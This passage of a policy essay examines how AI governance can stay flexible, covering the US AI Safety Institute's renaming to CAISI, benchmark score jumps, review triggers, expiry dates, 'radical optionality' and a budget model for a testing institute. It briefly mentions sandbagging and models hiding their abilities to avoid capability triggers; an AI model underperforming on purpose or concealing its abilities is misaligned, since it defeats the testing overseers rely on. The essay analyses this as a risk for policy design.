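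Ministers had shown that they could stop the project, and they chose it again when they set multi-year budgets, so the revival hardly counts as lock-in. Still, researchers will get the computer later, and suppliers have learned that a public announcement does not guarantee an order.

### The US AI Safety Institute

The US institute had a less secure start. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The institute tested advanced AI models and developed ways to assess their risks. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, a very small amount compared with the programmes in a defence review.

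A month after Trump's election, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought Biden's order and the institute's influence were both in danger. He also argued that such institutes were sturdier than binding rules because they built expertise and attracted less organised opposition. Trump revoked the order less than two months later. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

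| What survived? | Edinburgh supercomputer | US AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Still a national supercomputer | New name, without the word "safety" |
| Home | Edinburgh University | NIST |
| Staff | Not yet operating | Director left; less clear for other staff |
| Task | Computing for research | Still tests models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI |
| Budget | £800 million, then none, then up to £750 million | Still within NIST's budget |

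Testing outlasted the policy that created it and continued under the new name, with developers working with CAISI to evaluate models before release. By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing to make these evaluations compulsory. Khan points out that under this proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. CAISI would also need more staff and better tools before compulsory tests would be of much use.

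Leicht's argument is fairly convincing, though one case cannot establish why CAISI survived. The institute was cheap, it had no power to punish companies, and the new administration had its own uses for model testing. Any of these could be the reason, and they all suggest that CAISI survived because the government still wanted the work done, not because it was locked into keeping the institute.

### Rigidity or instability?

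There are good reasons to expect lock-in later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that early choices about technology and its governance can shape policy for a long time, using the history of the internet as an example. It recommends ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. The slow response to complaints about the EU's threshold makes this advice look sensible.

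So far, however, the better-documented problem is instability. The table shows how long four policies lasted before a government withdrew, shelved or postponed them.

| Policy | Start | Change | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip exports | January 2025 | Withdrawal announced, May 2025 | 4 months |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Site chosen, October 2023 | Shelved, August 2024 | 10 months |
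| Biden's order on AI safety | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 months |
| EU timetable for high-risk duties | Act in force, August 2024 | Postponed, July 2026 | 24 months |

All four changes came sooner than a three- or four-year review would have, and none followed a scheduled strategy review. The table leaves out policies that lasted, such as the National AI Initiative Act, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and CAISI's testing work, so it cannot show what share of AI policies governments reverse.

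Reversals are also easier to notice than lock-in, because a president revoking an order makes the news and a definition that nobody updates attracts little attention. Lock-in also takes time. The EU's Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and California's first review of its definitions is not due until January 2027. Few AI rules have been in force long enough to become outdated, and few public AI programmes have the long contracts that protect submarine and fighter programmes.

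AI policy can change quickly without keeping up with AI. The American reversals followed a change of president, and Britain shelved its supercomputer after a change of government and a dispute about unfunded promises. Of the four changes in the table, only the European postponement responded mainly to evidence about how the policy was working, and that evidence concerned late standards and missing authorities rather than what AI systems could do.

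## How reviews of frontier AI policy could stay flexible

The most capable AI systems can change a great deal between scheduled reviews. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This change took six months, which is a quarter of a two-year review cycle and an eighth of a four-year one.

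AI's practical skills are also improving quickly. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. Such estimates usually measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The table shows what the two rates would produce if they continued, though there is no guarantee that they will hold for four years.

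| Field and doubling time | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development, 7 months | 1.8 times | 11 times | 116 times |
| Cybersecurity, 5 months | 2.3 times | 28 times | 776 times |

### Why a higher score is not enough

Officials would need evidence that a jump in a benchmark score is relevant to their decisions before they changed a policy in response. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how well a system learns games, while governments have to decide about cyberattacks, jobs and the security of laboratories.

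The score also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard version lets a model carry forward notes it has saved. Another version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, and Astra scored 99.9 percent with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in that version even with its reasoning effort set to none.

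Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the standard version. If a law had required a review whenever a new model scored ten times as high as an earlier one, this mismatched comparison would have started a review. It gives a ratio of 12.8, while the like-for-like ratio is only 8.0.

Some policies also work equally well for strong and weak models. A law that makes developers publish their safety plans still works after models suddenly improve, whereas a threshold measured in computing power may soon cover the wrong ones. In the earlier formula, the best interval between reviews depends on how fast the policy becomes unsuitable, which can be much slower than the progress of AI. Different parts of the same policy may therefore need different intervals. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht similarly supports transparency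 rules and outside testing because they do not depend on one technical approach, but he doubts that such rules can settle the largest questions.

### Five designs

Governments could keep AI policy open to change in at least five ways.

| Design | What it changes | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter calendar | How often officials re-examine the policy | The responsible agency, then often the legislature | Reviews come late or change nothing |
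| Review triggered by a test result or an incident | The date of the next review | Whoever confirms the result or incident | False alarms, or developers who hide what a model can do |
| Delegated power over definitions | Which models or companies a law covers | A regulator | The regulator never gets round to it |
| Expiry unless renewed | What happens if nobody acts | The legislature | Useful policies lapse, or everything gets renewed |
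| Partly uncommitted funding | How much money can move quickly | Managers and budget officials | Other projects use up the money before it is needed |

### How rarely regulators plan to change their minds

Regulators of pollution, drugs and aircraft have long had to work with evidence that goes out of date. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American agencies that had prepared for this. They counted an agency as practising planned adaptation if it committed in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and somebody gathered new evidence for the purpose. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) presented the approach as an answer to the "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping regulation in step with technology.

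McCray and colleagues collected 32 federal initiatives for revising existing rules. More than half failed a basic check of whether the initiative had happened and had dealt with the substance of the rules. The failures included six promises of reviews every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of the six had been kept. One appears to have been a two-year review of defence programmes. Only five initiatives both gathered new evidence and changed rules, while several others did only one of these. The search was informal and may have missed other cases, but the results were hard to find even though four presidents, from Carter to Clinton, had ordered agencies to review their old rules.

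The most developed of the five is about air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency fell behind schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, the reviews tightened some standards and relaxed others. They also changed which airborne particles the EPA measured. It began with all suspended particles, then concentrated on those under 10 micrometres and later on those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform future reviews.

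The EPA had a research budget tied to the next decision and a legal duty that outsiders could enforce in court. A yearly review of AI policy that had neither could easily become another unkept promise. The European Commission was late with its first assessment under the AI Act, which is a discouraging sign.

McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies and companies dislike planned adaptation. Enforcing a rule that may soon change is awkward, an agency that changes its mind can look weak, and reviews use up scarce staff time. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Morgan (2014) encountered this resistance after proposing that the EPA revise its standard for carbon capture and storage every eight years, as needed. An industry group was alarmed until it learned that revisions would not affect existing operating licences unless there was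 a major risk.

A similar exemption for AI models already on the market might do less harm than one for power plants, because developers replace their leading models within months. It would be riskier for models that anyone can download, since people can keep using them for as long as they like.

### Starting a review from a test or an incident

Aviation shows how an event-triggered system can work. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident. Congress made it independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice. McCray and colleagues cite a count of well over 10,000 recommendations, of which the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80 percent. That figure counts easy and difficult recommendations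 equally, but it is still a good record for a body that cannot change the rules itself.

AI failures are harder to identify than air crashes because people may disagree about whether a failure was serious or even whether AI caused it. Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it as reports come in. They warn that investigators need funding, and that many cases in other fields go unreported even where reporting is compulsory.

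Even an obvious incident may not lead to a wider review. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the courts dealt with the student, but the weaknesses his program exposed remained.

A trigger based on a model's abilities could bring rules into force before anyone is harmed, but Leicht thinks such triggers work better in theory than in practice. Companies cannot tell when the rules will apply to them if the condition is vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel. With a precise condition, developers can train their models for the test or make them do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for a law that may have no effect for years.

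His technical objections are stronger against a trigger that imposes new duties than against one that only starts a review. If a false alarm takes up a month of officials' time and places no burden on companies, the trigger can be fairly vague, and developers gain less by avoiding it. Sandbagging could still prevent a necessary review, so it would be safer to have several triggers and keep the scheduled review in case they all fail. The EU already has a scientific panel that can issue alerts about models below its computing threshold. Developers should not be the only ones to judge whether a trigger applies. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this kind of judgement to the companies it regulated, with widespread "null compliance".

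### Definitions and expiry dates

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that regulators rather than legislators define which models a law covers, because regulators can update a definition faster. Its example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new law. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version.

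The final run accounts for only part of a model's development cost, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but the gap is large enough to support the argument. Winter and Bullock also acknowledge that legislators probably added the figure to reassure small companies, which could not have relied on a number that a regulator was free to change.

The EU's experience suggests that delegating the power to update a rule is not enough to keep policy flexible. The Commission can already change its computing threshold but has not done so. A legal deadline for it to confirm or change the threshold, and publish its reasons, would at least force a decision.

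A review may also need to change what a threshold measures rather than its number. Leicht describes how EU lawmakers drafting the AI Act first concentrated on finished systems, then added rules about how much computing went into training a model. Developers then began to get better results by using more computing when a model answers. The EPA could switch to measuring smaller particles as the evidence developed because its reviews covered the measure as well as the limit, and Bommasani and colleagues want AI regulators to be able to replace a measure in the same way. However, a regulator with that much freedom comes close to writing the law, and Winter and Bullock note that the US Supreme Court has recently restricted how far Congress can delegate such choices. As a compromise, the legislature could fix the threshold's purpose and let the regulator choose the measure.

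Expiry dates suit restrictions that depend on a guess about the technology. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later reduced to five, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock objected that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban early, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. A one-year ban would have carried much less risk. But because Congress passes so few laws, expiry is dangerous for anything worth keeping. In the earlier example of two legislators, one could end a useful programme by refusing to renew it, and a testing institute that lapsed would need a new law to return.

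### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's proposal for definitions is part of a larger strategy that they call radical optionality. It rests on four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they might cause or how best to govern them.
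3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. It takes years to build the capacity for that oversight, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. This means requiring developers to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, hiring experts and helping laboratories guard against theft.

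The first premise requires only a possibility, and the third is persuasive for anyone who accepts Winter and Bullock's comparison with nuclear weapons. The fourth is the most important and seems sound. Recruiting specialists, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers all take a long time, and private companies can pay many times a government salary. Governments differ widely in how prepared they are. Bullock (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI.

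The argument from these premises for almost unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. The same reasoning would justify almost any proposal with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government choose among them. They also treat money as the only constraint, although their own account of hiring suggests that experts are scarcer. Fist and colleagues give a more usable figure for CAISI of at least $84 million a year, with 184 staff.

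The best objection to the strategy is that delay may become entrenched. Winter and Bullock warn that rules are hard to change once a government has adopted them, but the absence of rules can be just as hard to change, because companies build products around it, customers come to depend on those products, and both then have reason to oppose new restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues give the early internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its security weaknesses persisted despite repeated warnings. By the time it had millions of commercial users, it was too late to make its basic design secure.

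Winter and Bullock could reply that they want reporting and testing to start now, so later legislators would know more. That answers the worry about ignorance, but a well-informed Congress may still be unable to pass a law, which would make the option to act later of little use. Congress could pass stronger powers in advance that take effect only under set conditions, and Winter and Bullock suggest some rules of this kind. But they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. This is a serious reason for caution, but it leaves unclear who could act quickly in a crisis.

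A government may also build capacity and never use it. If the danger never arrives, the spending was still worthwhile as insurance. It is worse if experts find a problem and the government does not act. McCray and colleagues found that the American highway safety agency had produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but the staff they interviewed knew of no case in which it had used them to revise a rule. An AI institute could reduce this risk by publishing its findings, with the minister legally required to respond to each one by a set date, even if only to reject it.

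Other critics fear the reverse, that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock respond that powers to gather information and test models leave officials little room for abuse. That is largely true, but powers this mild are probably also too weak to stop a dangerous release. Limiting officials to them therefore makes it more likely that the capacity will go unused.

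### Proposals from developers

AI companies have also proposed designs. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make CAISI permanent, speed up its hiring, give it access to classified computers and add new duties only as its staff and funding grow. Much of this overlaps with recommendations from Winter and Bullock and from the Institute for Progress, where Fist works. But OpenAI also wants each developer to keep the final decision on whether to release a model, which is clearly in OpenAI's own interest.

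Developers know more than anyone about how their models work, so governments should not ignore them. But governments should look most closely at the details that most affect a company's schedule, such as who decides what to do after a bad test result and what happens if the test is late. Winter and Bullock report that OpenAI and Anthropic did not oppose the basic idea of an American reporting rule proposed under President Biden, but asked to change how often they would have to report.

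### What should stay fixed

A policy can change quickly only if somebody has the people and equipment to find out what has changed. American standards for human nutrition became harder to update when funding for this work became uncertain. According to McCray and colleagues, the board responsible for the standards routinely reviewed them about every five years while it had core funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995, and the board now has to assemble sponsors for each review. Its 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed sponsorship from nine government agencies.

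An AI testing institute would have the same problem more severely. Suppose its budget came up for review every six months, with a one-in-ten chance each time that ministers would close it. After four reviews, it would have a 66 percent chance of still being open, so a specialist who turned down a much better-paid private offer would be accepting a one-in-three risk of losing the job within two years. Secure computing also takes time to install and approve, so it makes little sense to buy it for six months. The institute would also need to repeat some tests for years, because if they all changed with every budget, nobody could tell whether a new model was better or the test was just easier.

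All this supports deliberately keeping programmes going, but only the parts that take a long time to build. Stable funding can also protect an institute that has become useless. A government can limit this risk by guaranteeing funding for staff, computers and a core set of tests while leaving individual projects open to change. After four or five years, it should re-examine the guaranteed funding too, counting only the costs it can still avoid.

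### An illustration: an institute with £100 million a year

Suppose a government gives a testing institute £100 million a year, starting each January. It commits £60 million a year for four years to staff, secure computers and core tests. Another £25 million goes to projects, and managers reassign half of it every January and July. The remaining £15 million stays in reserve. An alarm triggers the release of £3 million for a quick check, and the finance ministry releases the other £12 million only if an outside panel confirms the result. The same split of the $84 million that Fist and colleagues propose for CAISI would be about $50 million, $21 million and $13 million.

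On 1 February, a new model completes simulated attacks on company networks that earlier models almost always failed. The institute's staff repeat the tests with different software around the model and check whether its developer had trained it on the same tasks. On 1 March, the panel confirms that the jump in ability is real. The institute uses the £12 million to rent more computing power, hire contractors and test defences for hospitals and power companies. In July, managers can add up to £12.5 million from less urgent projects. The table compares the money available for the new problem by each date under three budgets.

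| Budget | 1 February | 1 March | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All £100 million fixed | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £75 million fixed, £25 million reassigned | £0 | £0 | £12.5 million |
| £60 million fixed, £25 million reassigned, £15 million in reserve | £3 million | £15 million | £27.5 million |

The reserve lets work begin five months earlier than reassignment alone would, but only because the fixed budget has already paid for people who know how to run the check. The reserve can be used only once, so if there were a second jump in October, the institute would have to wait until January. If the new threat is permanent, the government will have to add to the fixed budget, because contractors hired with emergency money will leave when it runs out. The confirmed alarm should also bring forward the review of the rules for companies, since more testing does not by itself restrict what they release.

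Suppose the February result was a false alarm, and the improvement disappears when staff repeat the test with the standard software. The panel rejects the result, and the £12 million stays in reserve. The institute has lost £3 million and about a month of its experts' time. If the alarm had released the full £15 million at once, managers might have signed contracts for most of it before anybody found the mistake.

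Each check is cheap, but five false alarms in one year would exhaust the reserve. If only one alarm in five is real, the government spends £15 million on checks for every real jump it finds. If an early start is not worth more than that, the institute should require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. A model that hides its abilities may cause no alarm at all, and then the July reassignment is the next chance to respond to whatever staff have noticed in other ways.

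The institute should not confirm the alarm itself, because its managers would gain £12 million by doing so. In all five successful programmes that McCray and colleagues found, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided what to change. The reserve also needs a rule for unspent money. If the money expired in December, managers would be tempted to declare an emergency without good reason shortly before then. The government could let it carry over, up to a limit of perhaps £30 million, which would also help fund the response in a year with two jumps.
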